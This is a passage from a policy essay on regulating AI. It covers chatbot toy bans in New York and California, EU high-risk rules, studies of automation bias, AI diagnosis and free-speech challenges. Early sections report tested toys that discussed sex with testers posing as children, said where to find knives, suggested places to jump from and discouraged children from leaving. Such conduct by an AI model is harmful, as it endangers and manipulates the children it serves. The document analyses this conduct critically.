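Consumer groups have produced most of the public evidence about chatbot toys. PIRG tested four for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). According to the California committee, three of these ran on some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models. The testers found that safeguards varied between toys and sometimes failed completely. One toy discussed sexual topics at length and brought up ideas the testers had not mentioned (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that was among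 those tested, talked about sex and explained where to find knives and matches. FoloToy temporarily suspended sales of its AI toys after the findings came out.

In January 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media assessed the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that the group found more than a quarter of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, including remarks about drugs, sex and risky activities. But Bondu's maker said that thousands of families had used the toy during 18 months of beta testing without one report of unsafe or inappropriate behaviour, according to CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026).

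Both claims could be true, because testers set out to find failures and most families do not. But parents can report only what they overhear and recognise as a problem, and a three-year-old is unlikely to complain that a toy's advice was unsuitable. An absence of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. A company that had to prove its toy was safe would need to do more, such as letting independent researchers read a random sample of conversations, with the parents' consent.

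PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. The GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find dangerous things at home, and their safeguards became less reliable as conversations went on. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. Alilo sells its bunny for children as young as three, and had promised a rigorous review after the bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025. Kumma had improved and now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in long chats. PIRG also found problems unrelated to conversation, such as a Ropet robotic pet that took unexpected photographs of a researcher, even in a mode that is supposed to prevent it.

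Other failures came from responding cheerfully to dangerous ideas. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026), a press release from the sponsor of New York's toy ban, describes a tester who told a Miko robot about jumping off a bunk bed and asked where else to jump from. The robot suggested a tree, a bench, the roof or a window, and added a reminder to be safe. A filter that looks for sexual or violent words would probably miss an answer like this.

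These tests show that several toys on sale can produce answers that hardly any parent would accept. They are weaker evidence of how often children hear such answers, because adults chose the toys and steered the conversations. Kumma's improvement suggests that a company can fix bad content if it tries, but Alilo failed a second time, which suggests that public pressure alone will not be enough for some companies. The tests did not follow children over time, so they do not directly show whether the toys affect friendships or language.

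That longer-term question worries PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, who told Daily Voice that nobody will know all the effects until the first generation of children raised with AI companions grows up. If Cross is right, a five-year ban is too short to settle the question, and a worldwide ban would keep anyone from ever settling it, because no such generation would exist. Defenders of temporary bans can avoid this problem by requiring less than full knowledge before a ban ends. Researchers could find out within a year or two whether children who use the toys play less with other children, or become distressed when somebody takes the toy away.

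### New York's five-year ban

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State's ban on chatbot toys on 24 November 2026. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under, such as talking stuffed animals, robots and dolls. Hochul said children were hearing harmful and explicit things from toys their parents trusted.

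The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), in the version that the sponsor's press release cites, bans manufacturing, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing or selling a chatbot toy in the state. A chatbot toy is a children's toy with a built-in AI companion. The definition of an AI companion comes from an earlier New York law about systems that simulate a continuing relationship with the user, so a talking toy that only answers questions may fall outside the ban. The act has no separate exemption for educational toys or for toys that pass a safety test. Under this version, the ban starts on 22 February 2027, the ninetieth day after the signing, and expires five years later.

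The state's attorney general can ask a court for up to $15,000 a day for each violation without having to prove that the toy injured anyone. California's ban instead relies on an existing law under which a person must have suffered an injury to sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That requirement fits awkwardly with a ban meant to prevent injuries.

New York's penalty clause may have a gap too, because it names only operators, meaning businesses that operate or provide the AI companion in a toy. A shop that sells the toy clearly breaks the ban but might argue that it is not an operator. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general sue anyone who broke the ban.

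That draft, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also contained a plan for gathering evidence. It required the secretary of state, the attorney general, the mental health commissioner and the state's digital innovation office to publish a joint report within four years. They were to examine:

- the educational value of the toys and their effects at different stages of childhood;
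- whether children become dependent on them or use them in place of human company;
- how the toys respond when a child is in danger;
- whether parental controls work, and whether parents use them;
- what companies do with the recordings they collect.

This was close to what the waiting calculation requires. The report would have covered benefits as well as risks, and legislators would have had a year to act on it before the ban expired. But the later Assembly version omits the study. In June 2026 the sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, still described the ban as a pause "so experts can study the impact on kids", and the press release mentioned an interagency task force, although the version it cited required neither a study nor a task force. The agencies could do the study voluntarily, but without a legal duty or a deadline, New York could easily reach 2032 knowing little more than it does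 now. The enacted text of California's law, as it appears on GovBuddy, does not require a study either.

Even with a study clause, the ban would have made some of the questions hard to answer. Officials can examine a company's data practices without any child using the toy, but they cannot observe whether New York parents use the parental controls on toys that nobody there may buy. A university that lent chatbot toys to fifty families might also break the law, because the ban covers distribution and has no exception for research. California's wording does not mention distribution, so a free loan of toys bought in another state would arguably be legal there.

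The best remaining source of evidence is the other American states, most of which still allow the toys. Researchers could compare children in New York with similar children in Pennsylvania. A ban in one state might then be worthwhile, but only because children in other states had taken the risk. The more states ban the toys, the less researchers can learn this way.

### A ban on features

Children over 12 can still buy chatbot toys in New York, and children of any age may have access to a chatbot on a phone. A separate law addresses some of the same risks by restricting how the chatbot behaves. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). It prohibits companion chatbots from using a dozen features it defines as unsafe with anyone under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it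 is a real person, has emotions or has a real relationship with the child. The law also prohibits flattery, sexually explicit material and messages that encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour.

Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the law's sponsors, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that he wanted to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide and has sued OpenAI. The attorney general can sue companies that break the law, and courts can order them to pay damages, shut down a chatbot or destroy data. *New York bans AI toys with chatbots for children* (Kitson, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $25,000 per violation.

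This law is only partly precautionary. It bans features before anyone has measured how much chatbot flattery harms teenagers, but companies do not have to prove that a chatbot is safe before offering it, and news reports of the law mention no end date or required study. Teenagers can still use companion chatbots that lack the banned features, so the law may produce better evidence than the toy ban. Researchers could compare how much time teenagers spend with chatbots, and how lonely they feel, before and after January 2027, or in New York and a state without such a law. They would need to collect the first figures before the law takes effect, which leaves very little time.

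The drawback of a list of features is that companies must work out what it means. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined. She asked where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. For instance, a chatbot that praises a 15-year-old's essay may be giving deserved encouragement or just flattery. The toy ban avoids this difficulty because a shop can stop selling the product.

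### Schools and pilots

New York City's schools have gone furthest in combining a ban with a way to learn from it. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) describes a one-year moratorium that began with the 2026–27 school year. It covers about 600,000 pupils, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. The city is removing all generative AI software these pupils use themselves, and it has banned companion chatbots outright. Since the moratorium concerns software for pupils, it appears to leave teachers free to use AI for their own work.

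High schools have a limited exemption. Up to 50,000 pupils can join five pilot programmes, with at most five classes per school. The other pupils take lessons about AI twice a year.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani justified the moratorium by rejecting the technology industry's claim that AI-powered early education is inevitable and necessary. His argument is more about what children would lose by waiting than about the danger of AI. If young children can learn to read and count well without it, they lose little from a year's delay, and even a modest risk may be enough to justify the moratorium. His argument would be less convincing for pupils whom schools currently serve badly, such as a child with a disability who cannot get enough individual help.

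The pilots are useful only if they can change the city's next decision. Schools that volunteer probably have keener teachers, so good results might reflect the teachers rather than the AI. The city could avoid this by inviting more classes than it has room for, choosing among them by lottery, and comparing the chosen classes with the rest on tests that pupils take without AI. The moratorium lasts for one school year, so the city will have at most a year of results when it decides what to do next. That may be enough to detect a large effect on marks, but probably not a gradual loss of the ability to write unaided.

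The pilots are also in high schools, and good results there would not show that the software was safe for second grade. A 16-year-old who already writes well may use AI to improve an essay, but a seven-year-old might use it to avoid learning to write.

Norway banned generative AI in primary schools nationwide in June 2026. The EU's AI Act would not have done this, because its education rules cover AI that schools use on pupils, such as grading software, and not AI that pupils use for their own work. A national ban makes it harder than a city ban does to compare schools that use generative AI with schools that don't. Unless the Norwegian government lets some primary schools use generative AI for research, it will have to rely on results from countries with different curricula and languages.

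Testing the software on young children would expose some of the pupils these bans are meant to protect. Medical researchers face a similar problem with new vaccines, which they usually test on adults, then teenagers, and then younger children, stopping if they find serious harm. New York City could do the same by treating the high-school pilots as the earlier stage. If the pilots went well, it could run a small trial in a few elementary schools, with parents' consent, while the moratorium continued everywhere else.

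## The case for allowing risky uses on conditions

In the late 1950s doctors began giving pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, which left thousands of children with severe birth defects. The drug came off the market in the early 1960s. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on strict conditions. Patients had to join a registry, and women who might become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors now also use it to treat multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

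Supporters of conditional permission think governments should allow most dangerous uses of AI on conditions, because the danger usually depends on how people use a system. Software that ranks job applicants can shut out qualified people if nobody checks it for bias. But an employer who tests the software and reviews its rejections may hire more fairly than one who skims CVs without it. A ban would stop careful employers as well as careless ones from using the software, while a testing requirement would mainly affect the careless ones.

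This view also differs from precaution because a company may sell its product as soon as the product meets the conditions, even if some long-term effects are still unknown. Commercial aviation developed this way. Regulators certified aircraft, licensed pilots and changed the rules after crashes, and flying became very safe while airlines were already carrying passengers.

Outright bans would be rare, and would cover uses that have no legitimate purpose or that no safeguard could make acceptable. Nudification is an obvious candidate, but even the EU's ban on it lets a general image generator stay on sale if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against making nudified images (amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Some developers also set conditions by contract, as Anthropic does for uses it considers high-risk.

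### How a use becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk tier is a detailed attempt to write such conditions into law. A system can be classed as high-risk through product safety law or through Annex III, a list of uses.

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, such as diagnostic software. The AI is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to check the product's safety before sale. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law that amended the Act in July 2026, clarified this route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people.

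Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. It lists particular uses within each area. In education, these include deciding who gets a place, marking pupils' work and watching for cheating in exams, but not drawing up the timetable. EU legislators wrote the original list, and the European Commission can add a use in one of the eight areas if it is at least as risky as those already listed.

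A system with a listed use can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The exemption covers:

- narrow procedural tasks;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- spotting departures from someone's earlier pattern of decisions, without replacing that person's judgement;
- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make.

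A system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance or behaviour, is always high-risk. For other systems, the provider decides whether the exemption applies. The provider must record its reasons before launch and show them to a regulator on request, but it does not need anyone's approval.

### Software that marks essays

A company that sold schools software to read history essays and propose marks would have to meet the full set of duties, because a proposed mark influences the result. The software would probably be exempt if it only turned handwriting into text, or if it only told a teacher she had marked this class more harshly than her last, an example from the Act's preamble.

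The company must first identify the foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, such as a teacher accepting every mark without reading the essay. It must reduce the risks through better design where it can, consider whether the software could harm under-18s, and test the software before sale against measures it chose in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no limit on the number of wrong marks.

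The company must train and test the software on essays that represent the pupils whose work it will mark. If nearly all the essays came from native speakers at selective schools, the software might penalise a recent immigrant for unusual phrasing even though her grasp of history was sound. The company must look for and correct such biases, and under strict conditions it may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so.

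It must also build the software so that a teacher can understand its limits, override a mark and stop the system. The design must help teachers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

Unlike a drug company, the maker of marking software checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, a label that EU law already requires on toys and many electrical goods.

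The school has separate duties as the deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained staff who have the authority to overrule the software, and monitor its performance. It must keep the software's automatic logs for at least six months. If the school has reason to think the software threatens pupils' rights, it must stop using it and tell the company and the regulator.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a further grace period for systems already on the market. The original Act exempted such systems until their design changed significantly, with a final deadline of August 2030 for those meant for public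 authorities. A state school that buys marking software in 2027 might therefore use it for several years before the conditions apply.

The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They were still in draft in July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The nudification ban, which the EU adopted in the same amendments, took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. Conditions usually take longer to introduce than bans, because companies need guidance and technical standards before they can comply.

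### The chatbot that writes the essays

The same pupils may use a general-purpose chatbot to write the essays that the software marks. The AI Act's education rules do not cover that chatbot, as Stan points out, because its developer did not offer it for a use listed in Annex III. Yet it may affect a pupil's education more than the marking software does, since a year without learning to write is harder to make up for than a wrong mark, which she can appeal against.

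The chatbot could become high-risk if a teacher pasted the essays into it and asked for marks. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, and regular marking by a school would arguably count. The school would then be responsible for testing a model it did not build. The developer would have to help, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be put to high-risk uses. Few schools could comply, so most would have to stop using the chatbot for marking or break the rules and risk being caught.

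### California's audits

California has set conditions for companion chatbots on children's phones, which its toy ban does not cover. Newsom signed these conditions into law in Senate Bill 1119 (Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine) on the same day he signed the toy ban.

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) describes the bill, which would have prohibited offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexually explicit conversations with them. The 2026 law had much wider support. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Lecher reports that OpenAI also backed it.

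Most of the law's conditions apply from 1 July 2027, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, a company must assess the risks to under-18s and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The company must explain how it tested for each harm.

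Some safeguards are compulsory whatever the assessment finds. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may not chat for more than an hour at a stretch or two hours a day. Notifications and memory of past conversations are off, with some leeway for those aged 16 and 17. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a health problem. If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either alert a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

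An independent auditor must check whether the company has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and audits must be repeated every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, which could leave out many small companies that specialise in AI companions. Neither the company nor the auditor has to find out whether children who use the chatbot are worse off than children who don't.

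Legislators weakened the reporting rules as the bill progressed. In an earlier version, the auditor would have sent its report to the attorney general, who would have published a yearly report on all the audits. Under the final law, the company sends the attorney general a summary and posts a shorter one online. The attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause and must keep it confidential.

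The penalties could still be severe. A court can impose up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost up to $500 million. Families can also sue over certain violations that cause actual harm.

### Colorado's repeal

In 2024 Colorado passed a law similar to the EU's rules for high-risk AI. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a college place. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to assess their systems every year.

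Companies will never have to comply with Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state replaced before it took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms. Attempts to amend the law failed in the 2025 session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May.

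Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The law focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that it drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. A college that uses AI to help choose students will have to tell applicants. But this law will not require anyone to check beforehand whether the software discriminates, so applicants will have to spot and challenge bad decisions themselves.

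### Does human oversight catch errors?

Allowing a risky use on conditions works only if the safeguards do, and researchers have studied human oversight more than most other safeguards. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was incorrect. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

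Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. Half of them saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors.

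The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested decisions much closer to those in Annex III. In its experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

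In the two medical experiments, the researchers planted far more errors than a good product would make. Real errors would be rarer, but a teacher who has seen 200 sensible marks in a row may be even less likely to notice the next bad one. The participants also knew that their mistakes would not harm any patient, which may have made them less careful.

Human oversight can work when the person is better at the task than the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. As models improve, a human reviewer may therefore do less to prevent errors, although there may be other reasons to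 have one, such as accountability.

Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that helps doctors find growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may explain the drop. But teachers who rarely mark essays themselves could plausibly become worse at spotting a wrong mark.

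Supporters of conditions can accept that human oversight is poor and still defend marking software. Suppose the software marks 50 essays in 1,000 wrongly and teachers catch only 10 of those errors, leaving 40. If the same teachers would mark 80 wrongly when working alone, pupils are better off with the software. This is a good defence if somebody has measured both figures. The AI Act requires the company to test its software but does not clearly require anyone to measure how many errors teachers catch in practice.

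Audits have a different weakness in that companies may not carry them out. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether their tools fell under it. The EU's exemption from the high-risk tier also lets companies make the first decision on whether it applies, though a regulator can demand their written reasons.

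### Do conditions make bad uses respectable?

Annex III includes lie detectors and similar tools for migration authorities. If a system cannot tell from a traveller's face whether she is lying, better logs and trained border guards will not fix it. A company could still complete the paperwork and attach a CE mark. The AI Act's preamble says that the high-risk label does not make a use lawful under other laws, but an official choosing between products could easily mistake the mark for approval.

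The American scholar Ben Green made a broader version of this objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies require, and that the promise of oversight therefore makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. Green proposes that an agency first show that an algorithm suits the decision, and then produce evidence that the planned oversight works. These are still conditions on use, but a border lie detector would probably fail the first one.

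Supporters of conditions reply that governments can tighten them as evidence arrives, and that allowing a use helps produce that evidence. For example, logs and complaints about marking software could show which pupils it treats unfairly.

Aviation only partly supports this reply. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and the US regulator let the model keep flying. After a second crash in March 2019, which brought the death toll to 346, authorities around the world grounded it. US airlines could not fly it again for 20 months, while Boeing changed the flight-control software. The regulator had left much of the original safety certification to Boeing employees, much as the EU will leave the certification of marking software to its makers. Marking errors are also harder to notice than plane crashes, because a pupil who gets 12 out of 20 for an essay that deserved 14 may never find out.

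Governments have so far both loosened and tightened conditions on AI. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado repealed its law before any company had to comply, so neither could have been responding to evidence of how the conditions worked. California tightened its rules. Its 2025 law required companion chatbots to disclose that they were AI and have a protocol for self-harm, and Adam's Law added much more a year later, after Raine's death.

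Legislators could make the reply more convincing by putting an end date on the permission. For example, the maker of marking software might have to report every three years how many wrong marks teachers had caught, and how many they had missed in a sample that independent examiners marked again. If it could not produce good figures, the permission would expire and it would have to stop selling the software, without the need for a new law.

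## The case against restricting uses

Opponents of restrictions object to rules that single out AI before anybody has done any harm, though most of them accept that people who do harm with AI should answer for it. They would not require the seller of essay-marking software to get permission to sell it, or to prove anything every three years. If the software marked immigrants' essays unfairly, they would expect pupils to rely on existing discrimination laws.

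### Laws that already apply

Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a well-known version of this argument about the internet in a 1996 lecture, comparing a separate law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". People sell horses, race them and get kicked by them, but courts handle the disputes with the ordinary law of contract and negligence. Similarly, a swindler who imitates a grandson's voice to get money from a pensioner commits fraud whether or not he uses AI.

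Courts and regulators have already applied old laws to automated systems. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its hiring software automatically rejected women of 55 and over and men of 60 and over. Age discrimination in hiring had been illegal in the United States since 1967.

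The iTutorGroup case came to light partly by luck. According to the government's complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and got an interview. Few people would think to do that, and most never learn whether software or a person turned them down.

Supporters of bans also point out that a lawsuit comes after the injury. Opponents reply that the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful beforehand. It often does if victims can win, but to win they have to prove what caused the harm. Suppose 10% of children would have serious trouble making friends without a chatbot toy, and owning one raises the figure to 15%. Among 100,000 owners, 15,000 would have trouble, 5,000 of them because of the toy, but nobody could tell which 5,000. In an American civil court, a family normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury, and the chance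 is only one in three for any one of the 15,000. Every family could therefore lose, and the toymaker would pay no damages for the 5,000 children it harmed.

The argument that existing law is enough works best when the harm is quick and leaves a record, as when someone uses a cloned voice to empty a bank account. Product-liability suits over chatbots may also succeed if a transcript links a conversation to a death. The argument is much weaker for slow harms with many possible causes, the kind that most worries supporters of the toy bans.

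### Judgements that go out of date

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", allowing new technology by default and dealing with problems as they appear. One argument for this is that legislators cannot keep up with the technology. Kumma, the teddy bear, discussed sex and knives in 2025 but was cutting such conversations short a year later. If California's ban covers Kumma, shops there cannot sell it before 2031, however much it improves.

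Research is slow too. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's o1 published in *Science* in April 2026. The model dated from 2024, and OpenAI had since replaced it several times. A legislator who waited for such evidence and then wrote a permanent ban would be judging a product that hardly anyone still used. Giving the ban an end date reduces this problem, and legislators can also repeal a rule early, as Colorado's did.

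Rapid change is also a problem for anyone who wants to permit a use because of good past results. A chatbot toy can get its replies from a company's servers, so a bear that passed every safety test in January could be running on a different model in June. If last year's failures are weak evidence about this year's toy, so are last year's successes.

### What a ban on AI diagnosis could cost

A ban can also keep a useful system from people who need it. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system coordinates several AI agents that, like a panel of doctors, question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis before settling on one.

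The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO got 83% of the hardest cases right, a set of 304 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians got 36% right with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without. On a separate set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose 100 people with diseases as obscure as those in the journal could consult only a general physician. If the results carried over to real life, 36 would get the right diagnosis, compared with 83 if they could use the system. A law that reserved diagnosis for physicians, as Illinois reserves therapy for qualified people, could therefore mean 47 fewer correct diagnoses. In an interview quoted in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), Dominic King, who runs health at Microsoft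 AI, called the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply the biggest problem in providing care.

The comparison somewhat favors the system because, as Сизов notes, the physicians were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. According to Mikhail (2025), in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times*, Microsoft had already reported a score of 85% for an earlier version. The newer study's main advance was therefore a fairer test, which let some physicians look things up and added more typical cases. The emergency results are harder to dismiss because generalists do see such patients.

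The simulated patients also answered every question and took every test, whereas real patients may forget a symptom, lie about drinking or go home before a scan. Every journal case had a confirmed and usually uncommon diagnosis, so the 83% figure does not measure how often the system would alarm someone with an ordinary headache. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would live longer or recover faster. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

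The April study that Michigan Public reported partly fills this gap, because its experiments included 76 real emergency cases. In one example, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs got worse, and doctors suspected the medication was failing. The AI correctly suggested lupus instead, based on the patient's records. But it was giving a second opinion while doctors treated the patient.

Supporters of conditional permission can accept all of this evidence, since they would let hospitals use such a system after testing it. Whether a physician must approve each diagnosis is a harder question for them. If the system is better than the physician, the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled suggest that requiring approval could reduce the benefit, and patients who have no physician would get no benefit at all.

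### Adults and their advisers

Libertarians have a further objection that does not depend on how well AI performs. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that the state may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. Adults already take unlicensed advice from horoscopes, self-help books and relatives. On this view, if a woman who lives two hours from the nearest therapist decides that a chatbot is better than nothing at three in the morning, the legislature should not overrule her.

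The Illinois therapy law restricts people who offer therapy and exempts self-help materials, so a person can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about her divorce. But the law stops a company from selling her a chatbot as a therapist, even if the company is honest about what the product is and she wants to buy it. If the worry is that she might mistake the chatbot for a qualified person, a mandatory warning would address it while leaving her the choice.

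Supporters of the law can answer that a user may be in no state to choose. Someone who is suicidal may not judge a chatbot's advice well, and the company may know much more than the user about how the chatbot fails. That is a good reason to require chatbots to connect users to a crisis line, but a weaker reason to withdraw the product from every adult, including the many who only want to talk about a bad week at work.

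Mill explicitly excluded children from his harm principle, so companies that sell chatbots to children cannot invoke it. Opponents of the toy bans can instead appeal to parents' right to decide, but they then have to explain how parents can judge conversations they mostly do not hear.

### Who gains from a restriction

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Some opponents of AI restrictions suspect AI companies of the same motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using scare stories to win rules that suited it and hurt start-ups. The company denied this.

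There is some reason to suspect that restrictions protect their supporters from competition. OpenAI backed Adam's Law in California, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include therapists, backed that state's therapy law. Conditions with a fixed cost also burden small companies more. If an audit costs $200,000, a company with ten million users pays two cents per user, while one with 10,000 users pays $20.

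The argument that restrictions favor incumbents is stronger against conditions than against most bans. A ban on chatbot toys shuts out Mattel as completely as it does a start-up, and neither needs a compliance department to obey it. But a ban that reserves work for one profession directly protects its members from competition. Legislators can lighten conditions for small companies, as California did when it delayed their audits until 2032, but some risky products then go unchecked.

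A company's support for a rule is also poor evidence that the rule is bad. Honest drugmakers benefit when regulators keep fake medicines off the market, and so do patients.

### Generated text and images as speech

In the United States, opponents can take some of these arguments to court, because the First Amendment to the Constitution protects speech from government restriction. Although a computer program has no constitutional rights, the legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that restrictions on AI output can violate people's rights. The company that shapes a model's answers may have a right to speak through it, and users have rights to receive information and to use the model for their own speech.

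Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. A statement can be protected even if it is a lie. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals. The traditional exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, usually require proof that a lie did specific harm or benefited the liar.

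### California's election deepfake laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video parodying Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, narrated by an AI imitation of her voice. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Governor Newsom denounced it. On 17 September Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, and the lawyers sued within minutes.

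The first law, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed realistic fakes of a candidate saying or doing something that never happened, if the fakes were reasonably likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue for damages. Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a disclaimer.

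Judge John Mendez suspended the law in October 2024. On 29 August 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) that:

- AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, since it penalised fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so strict scrutiny applied;
- the law went beyond the exceptions for defamation and fraud, because nobody had to prove an actual injury;
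- California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes;
- the state had not used the least restrictive means, so the law was unconstitutional;
- the law was also too vague, and no part of it could survive separately.

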